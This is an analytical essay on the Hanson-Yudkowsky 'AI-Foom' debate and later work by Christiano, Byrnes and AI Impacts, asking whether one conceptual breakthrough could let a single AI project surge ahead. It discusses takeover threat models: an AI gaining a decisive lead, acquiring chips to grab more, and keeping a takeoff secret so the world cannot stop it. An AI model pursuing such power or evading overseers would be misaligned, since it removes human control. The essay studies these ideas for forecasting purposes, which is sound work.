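# Yudkowsky's insight argument: can a single conceptual breakthrough make AI jump ahead?

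## What did Yudkowsky mean by an insight, and why would one make AI jump ahead?

The insight argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that one sufficiently general idea about how intelligence works would make a wide range of problems easy to solve, and that whoever had the idea first could move far ahead of everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it forward in November 2008 during a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They answered each other in several dozen posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts, along with their own comments and guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

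Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would improve its own abilities within weeks or hours, until it was far more capable than anything else in existence. Most critics, he noted, objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the idea that the rise would stay in one place. Hanson wrote in the collected debate that historical trends pointed to a transition, sometime in the next century, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster, but he expected the world at large to share in that growth. They therefore disagreed mainly about local takeoff, a rapid rise in capability confined to one project or system, which leaves its rivals far behind.

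### Search, large ideas and sudden jumps

Yudkowsky starts by describing problem-solving as a search through a set of possible solutions, called the search space, whether the problem-solver is evolution, a person or a program. In his example, shuffling a car's parts at random would almost certainly not produce a working vehicle, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements work. On this view, a mind is powerful to the extent that it can find such small targets in a large space. Anything that shortens the search makes the mind more effective, even if its hardware stays the same.

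A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above what past progress would have predicted. Lumpiness is the degree to which the value of progress in a field comes from a few large ideas rather than many small ones. The two are easy to confuse, but a field can have either without the other. Hanson listed "lumpy design" among the factors that widen the gap between competitors, because a product's quality varies more when it depends more on a few crucial choices.

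The first nuclear reactor shows how small steps can produce a jump. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of graphite and uranium, each much like the one before. A chain reaction sustains itself if k, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, is at least 1, and dies away if k is lower. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57, and it did, though adding layer 57 took no big idea. Yudkowsky recounts in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) that the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes at a k of 1.0006.

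The debate also covered the opposite case, a large idea with a gradual payoff. Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart had seen something important but that it gave his group no runaway lead. In Yudkowsky's account, the mouse did spread around the world, but so broadly and slowly that its effects blended into ordinary economic growth. So even if AI depends on a few great ideas, that alone does not show that capability will leap when someone finds one.

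### The insight passage

In his post of 24 November 2008, Yudkowsky defines an insight as a chunk of knowledge that reduces the effort of solving a whole range of problems. His main example is Newton's calculus. Someone who knows calculus can use the same method for problems about motion or changing quantities instead of working out each one from scratch. Yudkowsky calls such knowledge a master key. He says it is possible because some search spaces are compressible, meaning that their good solutions share a regularity. A mind that grasps the regularity can skip most of the search.

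*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* illustrates life without insight through a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic. They first evolve the ability to add five, which helps them survive, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. Special cases accumulate until they cover almost everything the creatures encounter. General addition would then bring no reproductive advantage, so it never evolves. Yudkowsky tentatively suggests a possible real counterpart, from memory. People recognize groups of up to five objects at a glance but need a noticeable moment for seven, perhaps because the brain has built-in detectors only for small numbers.

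In the parable, evolution tries variations close to what already exists and keeps those that work. People can also ask why a solution works and apply the answer to problems that look different. Yudkowsky considers this last step essential, since an insight captures what is good about an idea apart from any single point in the search space. This can happen at several levels. Calculus is useful apart from the theory of gravity, mathematical physics apart from calculus, and mathematics apart from physics.

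Evolution has something close to insight. When the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, first appeared, it could make a far wider range of proteins than the cell was using, which made many later adaptations easier. Yudkowsky thinks some types of neuron probably carry general learning rules that evolution reused in the same way. A reader of the post proposed the Hox genes as another example, because they let evolution vary the length of all an animal's legs at once instead of one leg at a time. According to the post, a strong human insight differs from these because applying it gives the answer with hardly any search.

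Yudkowsky says that insights cascade, because one can lead to another, and major ones in history often have. But he denies that they cycle, since nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful, then three times as powerful. A single insight therefore gives a large gain once, and further gains depend on finding new ideas.

The other sources of discontinuity on his list are ways gains might continue. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as farming led to debt records and so to writing. In a cycle, a process feeds its output back into its input in a regular way, as happens with neutrons in a reactor. In recursion, an AI redesigns its own thinking. "Magic" is Yudkowsky's word for advances that a smarter mind might find but people today cannot foresee, as Victorians could not foresee nanotechnology.

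### How much difference scope makes

A made-up example shows why the definition covers a whole range of problems. Suppose a project faces 100 problems and each takes 10 units of effort to solve, for a total of 1,000. An insight takes 50 units to find and reduces the effort for every problem to 1 unit. The project then needs 50 units for the insight and 100 for the problems, or 150 in total, which is less than a sixth of the original effort.

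If the same insight applies to only 10 of the problems, the total is 960: 50 for the idea, 10 for the problems it covers and 900 for the other 90. The idea is as brilliant as before, but it saves only 4 percent. In general, an insight that covers n of the problems brings the total to 1,050 − 9n, so it is worth finding only if it covers at least six.

In a comment under the post, Hanson accepted the definition and replied that insights differ enormously in scope. He wrote that their scope probably follows something like a power law, with many insights that help on a few problems and a few that help on a great many. The wide ones give a lasting advantage, while the narrow ones are useful only as long as their problems still matter. If he is right, a newly found insight will usually resemble the 960 case, and a project may wait a long time for one like the 150 case.

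He gave no data, and a power law alone does not settle the question, because it implies only that wide insights are rarer than narrow ones by some steady ratio. If an insight is worth as much as the number of problems it covers, the answer depends on that ratio. When insights with ten times the scope are a hundred times as rare, most of the value of progress comes from the many narrow ones, but when they are only three times as rare, most of it comes from the few wide ones. Yudkowsky did not dispute the general shape of the curve. In a later post he guessed that the quality of available ideas follows a bell curve, a power law or something similar. The two men disagreed about how steep the curve is, and above all about what it looks like for ideas about intelligence.

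### EURISKO, a program that stalled

The day after the insight passage, Yudkowsky posted a sequel containing the nearest thing he had to a test case, a program called EURISKO that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to design circuits, as well as fleets for the war game Traveller. It became Traveller champion without having played a human before. EURISKO also had heuristics for inventing heuristics, and it could revise those too. For instance, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

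Yet EURISKO's improvements to itself did not produce enough further improvements to keep it going, even though Lenat pruned the heuristics by hand. In the collected debate, Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight. EURISKO changed itself either by blind variation or by simple fixed rules, and neither gets through a large search space quickly, so its access to its own workings was of little use. This makes insight more important than its place on a list of five suggests, because recursion apparently needs it to make progress.

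Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his earlier posts, and on 1 December Hanson gave the explanation himself. Lenat had concluded that researchers overrate the importance of a system's basic design, or architecture, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He therefore went on to Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to read and learn for itself. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that the main limit was how much a program knew, and that adjusting the rest of the system could help only to a point.

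Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. His test was to replace every English word in a program with a random symbol and see what the program could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, whereas Cyc would keep almost nothing apart from a little logic and counting. Hanson replied that doing the same to a person would destroy their ability to hold a conversation, so it was hardly a fair test of knowledge.

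EURISKO is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's argument because it is a single program, and a shortage of either good ideas or knowledge would explain why it stalled. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson cited an experiment that added one or the other to see which would revive it. Which explanation is right matters for the larger dispute, because knowledge accumulates piece by piece and many developers can contribute to it. Hanson concluded that if architecture is overrated, a takeoff that starts from a brilliant architecture is less plausible.

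### What the post concludes

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* ends its discussion of insight by predicting that human programmers who have insights into intelligence "may acquire discontinuous advantages" over those without them. It also predicts that AIs will go through discontinuities of their own when they become able to do AI theory, meaning they can work out for themselves how minds should be designed.

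Yudkowsky said only that the first prediction, about having a particular idea, might come true, but he stated the second, about gaining the ability to have such ideas, without qualification. In a post of 2 December, he made the second his main expectation about insight. He wrote that an AI that could fully take over its own improvement would need to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code. He expected this at about the level of human ability, but admitted that he did not trust the intuition behind the estimate.

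An AI could reach that point by a long series of modest steps, like Fermi's layers. One path Yudkowsky thought possible begins with programmers who have little or no fundamental insight. They build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very clever human, and only after that gains insight into intelligence and accelerates. A single human breakthrough was therefore just one possible route to the jump he feared.

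### What a local jump would require

One idea can carry one project far ahead of the rest only if four conditions hold. The idea must apply widely, and the project must be the first to find it. It must produce gains quickly with the resources available, and rivals must fail to copy it before the lead has grown. The argument fails if any of these conditions does, though neither man set them out in this form.

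In the post, Yudkowsky argued directly only for wide scope, and his conclusion needs more than he showed. Calculus and the ribosome show that such discoveries exist, but not that there is one for intelligence. On that question he relied partly on the evolution of the human brain. On 11 December he stated his position that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights, and added that he had not yet said much to support it.

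Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed on how large the gain would have to be. Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it about a million times, which he considered nowhere near enough for one AI to take over the world. Yudkowsky set a lower bar, suggesting that an AI past its critical point would need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to reach advanced nanotechnology, and could go on from there. An insight that cut the resources needed for every problem tenfold, as in the toy example, would supply only the first factor of ten, so even on Yudkowsky's figures one breakthrough would have to set off others.

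The post offers no argument about whether an insight of this kind remains undiscovered. Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 7 December, comparing AI researchers to alchemists who memorized recipes because they did not know that chemistry existed. Hanson answered that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone who counts on future insights has to ask how often they occur and how many would be needed. He did not find the track record encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights into intelligence exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time, and how large a group that would take. He was right to separate the questions, but the argument needs a favorable answer to both.

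The post also gives no reason to expect a quick payoff. An insight can make each problem much easier to solve and still take decades to apply, if applying it requires new machines or long experiments. Yudkowsky gave a reason in his post of 2 December. Processors already ran two billion steps a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, and he thought computing hardware was far ahead of AI theory. The right theory could then be used at once on existing machines. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the missing insight would work well on the computers of the time, without needing much larger ones.

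The post compares programmers who have an insight with programmers who lack it, but does not address how soon the others could get it by copying. Yudkowsky took this up on 3 December. He argued that AI programs differ so much in design that they cannot easily exchange what they have learned or the changes they make to their own code, so improvements will tend to stay where they arise. But he made an exception for abstract insights, which would be easier to trade and, if major, well worth selling. He added that in practice only a few algorithms come into general use.

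The exception is awkward for the argument, because an insight is powerful when it is compact and independent of any particular program, and those same qualities let a rival learn it from a paper or a departing employee. In the toy example, a rival who learns the insight from someone else needs 100 units to solve all 100 problems, while the discoverer needed 150. Hanson had listed information leaks among the forces that keep competitors close together. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than the earliest forms of life mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Secrecy could slow such leaks, and Yudkowsky thought a project could maintain it for a while, though he was discussing a different danger. Hanson had pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that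 keeping security for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of."

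## Does innovation usually come in large pieces or in many small ones?

Hanson opened the 2008 debate, twelve days before the insight passage, with a post about an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself and use them to build better ones, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools sometimes do improve one another in a rapid burst, but that the burst usually runs out quickly, and that no more than three such bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

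Engelbart's team was the closest real example Hanson knew. In *Friendly Teams*, posted on 15 November, he denied that the team fell short because it missed a few key insights. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software. He argued that most tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. Engelbart's tools did not seem to have made his own people radically productive, even at improving tools.

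Yudkowsky thought a lack of recursivity explained much of why Engelbart did not take over the world as human brains had. He defined recursivity as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its own work or a change in its own design. A computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain.

The case fits both explanations. The team ran out of money, so nobody knows what it would have built with another twenty years of funding, and Hanson's claim about time travel is a guess.

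### Large advances and leaks

In *Friendliness Factors*, posted the next day, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and listed fifteen factors that affect how far ahead the best product will be. He listed lumpy design, which affects how large a lead can get, separately from information leaks, which affect how long it lasts.

Suppose 100 teams each find one improvement a month, and each improvement makes a system 1 percent better. A team that hides its own work for a year while reading everyone else's will end up only about 13 percent ahead, because each improvement it hides is small. Now suppose one team finds a method that makes its system ten times better. If rivals need two years to work out the method, the team keeps its tenfold lead for that long. But if an engineer leaves after a month and explains the method to a competitor, the lead lasts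 a month plus the time the competitor needs to rebuild its system.

A team can also get ahead in other ways. Hanson listed several, including unequal resources and early wins that make later wins easier. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added others, including differences in how competitors are designed and how much they share values. He thought AI projects with different values would be less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

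The two men had argued about this ten years earlier on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, quotes Hanson's argument that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Because good AI programmers need years of reading and experience, Hanson concluded that little insights matter a great deal. Yudkowsky answered that the essential idea of general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand. He then summed up five well-known AI systems and approaches, including neural networks and EURISKO, in a line or two each.

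His answer weakens Hanson's inference, because a long apprenticeship may mean only that a large idea is hard to absorb. It also matters for copying, because if rivals need years to understand a short idea, its discoverer can keep a lead for a while even after publishing it. But general relativity takes years to learn partly because students must first learn a lot of other physics and mathematics, and experts in a rival AI project would already have most of the necessary background.

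### Minds compared with cities

Hanson's case for small innovations also rests on his view of what minds are made of. In *Wrapping Up*, posted on 7 December 2008, he defined a system's content as its small, modular features and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. He described an AI industry in which most developers follow common architectural standards, share content and compete for customers. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get vastly ahead. He thought AI researchers kept trying variations on a few architectural ideas, in systems that had far too little content.

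Hanson compared minds to cities in a February 2010 post, *Is the City-ularity Near?*. By one estimate, the land in and around New York City was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people there had organized themselves. Nobody understands at a deep level why the city works so well. In principle, someone with a brilliant theory of cities might build a far better one in the desert, draw in the world's population and grow rich enough to conquer everyone else. Hanson said people don't worry about this because they don't believe such a theory exists. Cities work well mostly because they get many details right. He thought the same was true of minds, and that they have so many interdependent parts that gradual improvement works best.

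The analogy explains his view better than it supports it, because it assumes the point in dispute, that minds resemble cities in the relevant way. Yudkowsky usually replied by comparing people with chimpanzees. In response to *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson's post defending Lenat's project, he wrote that chimpanzees have much the same gross brain structure as people and share 95 percent of their DNA, yet nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson replied that computers already did many things no one could train a chimpanzee to do, so researchers should develop whatever weak abilities seemed most likely to lead to stronger ones.

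In an in-person debate with Hanson in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, Yudkowsky developed the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees know some things that people do not, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but this knowledge doesn't put them ahead in any branch of science. He took this as strong evidence that architecture decides who can compete. Hanson agreed that something important had happened to humans. He suspected that it was the ability to pass on culture, and asked how many more changes of that size were still to come. He said that if someone improved the brains of a group of people and left them isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had accumulated.

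They also disagreed about whether AI developers would share their work. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and used little of one another's content. Hanson said this was normal for researchers building demonstrations. He compared them to the first car inventors, who did not have to fit their machines to roads and filling stations, whereas an established car industry had to match its products to those of many other firms. He added that a programming language with many users improves faster because more people work on it. Yudkowsky suspected that their hosts had a language of their own, which someone in the audience described as esoteric. Hanson acknowledged that a specialized tool could have advantages, but said it would have fewer people to improve it.

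Hanson's view also led him to predict, wrongly, that serious AI projects would import Cyc's hand-entered knowledge. He thought AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Developers instead trained large language models directly on ordinary text. That counts against his judgment about where the content would come from, though the models do take in an enormous amount of content.

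### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, whereas earlier versions had also studied human games. Yudkowsky stressed that the new program discarded everything people had learned about Go and played better as a result. It also improved very fast, without redesigning itself. He thought this fit his own picture of AI far better than Hanson's, in which a machine would have to acquire much of what human civilization already knew.

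The example is strongest as evidence about content, because a good learning method made centuries of human knowledge unnecessary, at least in Go. But unlike most practical problems, Go has a few exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games and determine who wins each one, so the program could easily produce its own experience.

In reply to the claim about lumpiness, Hanson wrote that a single big gain in AI should not much change an estimate of how large such gains usually are, just as one unusually large terrorist attack or earthquake should not much change the estimate for those events. Two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

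An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose gains as big as AlphaGo Zero occur independently, averaging one per decade on Hanson's view and five per decade on Yudkowsky's. Exactly one such gain in a given year is then about three times as likely on Yudkowsky's view, and exactly two are about 17 times as likely. But exactly one in a whole decade is about 11 times as likely on Hanson's view. So a single gain is some evidence, and how much depends on the period counted. Hanson's comparison with earthquakes also assumes a long record, and AI had a much shorter one.

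In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson could always say current systems were still too narrow. He asked what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending.

### The citation test

In March 2018, Hanson proposed using citations to answer this question. If a field advances through unusually large discoveries, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. Anyone who thinks AI advances this way should therefore expect citations to be more unequal in machine learning than in other fields, at least in recent years.

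Comparing disciplines requires a common scale, since biologists may cite far more papers than mathematicians do. Hanson relied on an article in *Science* that divides each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. A paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 10 scores 3, and so does a paper with 6 citations in a field that averages 2. The scores in most disciplines follow nearly the same distribution, which is roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve.

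If innovation in machine learning came in larger pieces than in other fields, the bell curve for the logarithms of its papers' citation counts should be wider. When the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 1, the top 1 percent of papers receive about 9 percent of all citations, compared with about 37 percent when it is 2. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look like most other fields, but he gave no figures for it. He later suggested checking the value and citations of patents as well.

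Hanson also pointed out that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. The best paper of the year would then receive about the same multiple of the average citation count whether it was slightly better than the second best or a thousand times better, and every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress was. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields. But the near-identical curves he cited are what one would see if citations depended only on rank. In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he allowed that fields might differ in a more fundamental way that citations do not show. Equal curves for machine learning and other fields would therefore be only weak evidence for Hanson's view, while a much wider curve for machine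 learning would be stronger evidence against it.

*Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the term, raises another doubt about the citation test. The test can show whether progress in AI is unusually lumpy, but Yudkowsky's argument may not depend on that. If a few papers in every field receive far more citations than the rest, ordinary progress may already be lumpy enough for one AI team to jump ahead.

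In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also cited records of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. They show some jumps in performance, but even the largest are a small part of the total improvement. He said a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well, which spreads out its effects. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. He said he would reconsider if he saw more cases in which one innovation greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

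### How rare are discontinuities?

AI Impacts approached the question through the history of technology in general. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) measures a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken on the past trend. The researchers extend that trend, using judgment about its shape, and compare the new result with it. For example, they found a jump in chess program ratings in 2007 worth a little more than five years of progress at the earlier pace.

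Jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress seemed to be rare on measures that people cared about. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. It concluded that the base rate was extremely low and that none of the arguments it had examined, including the argument that one simple algorithm might be enough, justified expecting a large jump in AI. It still treated the question as open.

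The count leaves out measures that start at zero because jumps on them are uninformative. For example, the first scooter of a new brand is infinitely far above the previous trend for that brand. AI Impacts argued that this exclusion does little harm, because an important invention should also cause a jump on some broader measure that people were already improving. Hanson himself named nuclear weapons as a case where one innovation brought much of the value. The yield of the largest nuclear bomb began at zero, so the rule would exclude it. But people had been trying to get more energy out of each kilogram of explosive long before 1945, and the jump on that measure would count.

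Like Fermi's reactor, the bomb was a jump that came from small steps. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post observed that the yield stayed at zero through many improvements and then went straight to 22 kilotons. *Lumpiness* describes the same possibility for AI, where many small insights might make little difference until one supplies a missing part. Hanson had accepted a version of this in 2011. He said that a computer emulation of a human brain is useless when it is almost right and works as well as a person once it is right. If computing were cheap at that point, the first team to succeed could run many copies at once. He considered this timing relatively unlikely, but it could give one team a sudden lead even if most innovations are small.

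A low base rate is a starting estimate, and specific evidence can change it. Suppose one technology in 50 produces a large discontinuity, and AI has some feature that is ten times as common among those technologies as among the rest. The chance for AI then rises from 2 percent to about 17 percent. People who expect a jump need to identify such a feature and show that it is associated with jumps. AI Impacts had not found one. It said it would expect more discontinuities if recent AI had produced a substantial one on a measure that researchers had already been working to improve. It had not investigated whether AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned several games, was such a case.

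Hanson has also argued that the world economy's doubling times have been relatively steady because innovations are typically tiny compared with the whole economy (quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's response). Steady growth is good evidence that no single past invention transformed the world overnight. It is much weaker evidence about how lumpy progress is within one field, because thousands of jumps in different industries at different times can add up to a smooth total.

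In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) restated his position by calling three conditions for a local takeoff each "quite rare": very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for a long time. If each had a 1 in 20 chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8,000. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first two are probably correlated, since an AI that could improve itself would also progress quickly. If every broad technology were also lumpy, the chance would be 1 in 400.

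## Is there a simple core of intelligence still to be found?

People who expect AI to jump despite the low base rate often argue that intelligence is simpler than it looks. If one algorithm or a few ideas account for most of what makes people intelligent, researchers could find them in one or a few steps, and the first system to use them would far outperform the rest. Participants in the debate often call this the "secret sauce" of intelligence. Proponents draw their evidence mainly from the human brain.

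### Chimpanzees, genes and the cortex

People evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in only about seven million years, a small part of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) scales this to the history of AI, which dates from the mid-1950s. On that scale, the step from chimpanzee to human would take about a year, though Alexander calls the comparison forced. He also points out that neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and people, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

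Few large changes to the brain could have happened in so short a time, but that doesn't tell us which change mattered. If it was the ability to pass on culture, as Hanson suspected and AI Impacts suggests, a better algorithm would help a single AI much less than the comparison implies. Language models also already draw on human culture, because they learn from what people have written.

The genome limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and must also specify the rest of the body. This limit is loose, since 750 megabytes could describe a machine with many thousands of separate parts. Even the 5 percent of DNA that Yudkowsky says people do not share with chimpanzees comes to almost 40 megabytes. Time is the tighter limit, because natural selection needs many generations to spread each useful gene.

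The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, provides a third argument. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, describes it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. He believes that nearly all of the cortex runs the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. People have used this one design for farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but they conflict, and nobody has turned one into a program with the cortex's abilities. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm still to discover.

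The uniformity of the cortex is the best of these arguments, because it suggests that one algorithm can learn many skills. But rats and chimpanzees have a layered cortex too, so the algorithm alone can't explain why only people build rockets. Researchers may already have a simple, general learner. The transformer, the 2017 neural network design that underlies today's language models, consists of nearly identical layers and learns many skills.

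AI Impacts allowed for both possibilities in its version of the argument, called "one algorithm". If researchers don't have the algorithm yet, capability might jump when they find it. If deep learning is already the algorithm, further progress depends mostly on hardware and would usually be gradual. The group replied to the first possibility that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. It said it would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Supporters have mostly offered striking examples, which cannot show how often simple inventions fail to cause jumps.

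### Christiano's objections and Yudkowsky's answers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the comparison with chimpanzees in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which depended little on inventing tools or doing science. A trait can change suddenly when nothing has been selecting for it. But AI developers work directly on usefulness, so they should adopt any easy change that helps as soon as they can. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales explode when it finally opens one, but few companies would make that mistake.

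Christiano also argued that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world. If one project could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, another could profitably have spent half as much on a weaker one six months earlier. He therefore predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be very fast, since doubling now takes about 25 years. According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

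Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky agreed that earlier versions nearly always exist but denied that they have nearly the same effects. In his view, a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of them flew at a somewhat lower speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions.

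These examples also support Christiano's view. The Wright brothers crossed a threshold in December 1903, but their first powered flight lasted 12 seconds, and airplanes took years to become useful for much. Bitcoin handled very few transactions in its first year. Crossing a threshold causes a jump in effects only if the new technology is already good enough to matter, or soon becomes so.

Yudkowsky accepted that progress should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim for general ability, which evolution did not do. But he maintained that comparing chimpanzees with humans still shows something about which designs are possible. Evolution selected people for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could later build nuclear plants. Because natural selection adds few genes in so short a time, he inferred that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can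 make it capable in many fields at once. He thought Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently without showing that it would.

The inference is good evidence that such a design exists. But Christiano's point was about timing, and developers could find a weak, expensive form of the same design early. Yudkowsky called something close to this "very plausibly true". He doubted only that the weak form would take years to become important once developers gave it a hundred times more compute. Alexander, who followed the whole exchange, concluded that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight.

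### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes has made the fullest recent case that the core has yet to be found. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning the ability to work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. For example, he thinks they can't found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. In his essay he asks what would follow if superintelligence required a different algorithm, closer to the brain's, but he doesn't defend the prediction about language models.

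Byrnes guesses that once such a system did anything impressive, developers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects such a system to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two calendar years, and possibly in no time if one training run crosses both thresholds.

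He also thinks that one consumer gaming GPU could train a system to human level. That implies about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten data-center chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 23 days for this, not far from the couple of weeks that Byrnes considers realistic. His estimate rests on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

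He gives a low figure for research because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, gives them no clear way to go beyond what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games, so any obstacle to superintelligence would also stop it from doing important work that language models cannot. By the time it could do that work, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. They could then add neurons, increase its speed and let copies share what they learned.

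On this account, the jump does not require an AI to improve itself. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much emphasis on self-improvement, because an AI good enough at AI research would already have crossed the critical gap. This makes the human insight more important than it was in Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, but training would be so cheap that Byrnes estimates tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known. He still expects one AI to gain a decisive lead, partly because the first AI to acquire extra chips could use them to acquire more.

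One objection is that someone would probably have found such a valuable idea already. Byrnes concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare but names a few, including wheels on suitcases. He adds that researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. Another objection is that a new paradigm would be just one more kind of machine learning. Byrnes answers that different methods can turn compute into performance at very different rates.

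### Would weaker versions come first?

One reader replied under the essay that a less efficient version would arrive first and run on a large cluster. The reader expected someone to use far more compute to train a system that could automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, and the gains would then become part of the existing trend. Even a simple core can take years to develop. The reader thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers needed many years to get from that core to current systems.

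The same reader used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much more compute a program needs to go from skilled to superhuman play. Ten times more compute raised that program's skill by about two to four standard deviations of human Go skill. A skilled player is perhaps two standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5, so the reader estimated that closing the gap would take 30 to 300 times more compute. A company with a large data center could supply this quickly, but someone with a single gaming GPU could not.

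Another reader argued that evolution probably assembled the brain's algorithm from many parts that were each useful alone, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps right away. If there are 20 such parts, the reader said, researchers might find a few, build an expensive or mediocre AGI, and need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a version with only some of the parts would do nothing language models couldn't already do, so it would impress nobody until almost all the parts were in place. A third reader noted that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may not have a working engine until they add the last piece, even though its inventors improved it in useful steps.

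Byrnes makes the figure of 0 to 30 person-years easier to defend, but he does so by starting the count after most of the work is done. Ideas could then develop slowly even if their visible effects were sudden. His claim about the gaming GPU is harder to defend, because anyone who recognized a promising algorithm would have every reason to try a crude version on a large cluster before refining it to run on one chip.

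### The Riemann hypothesis

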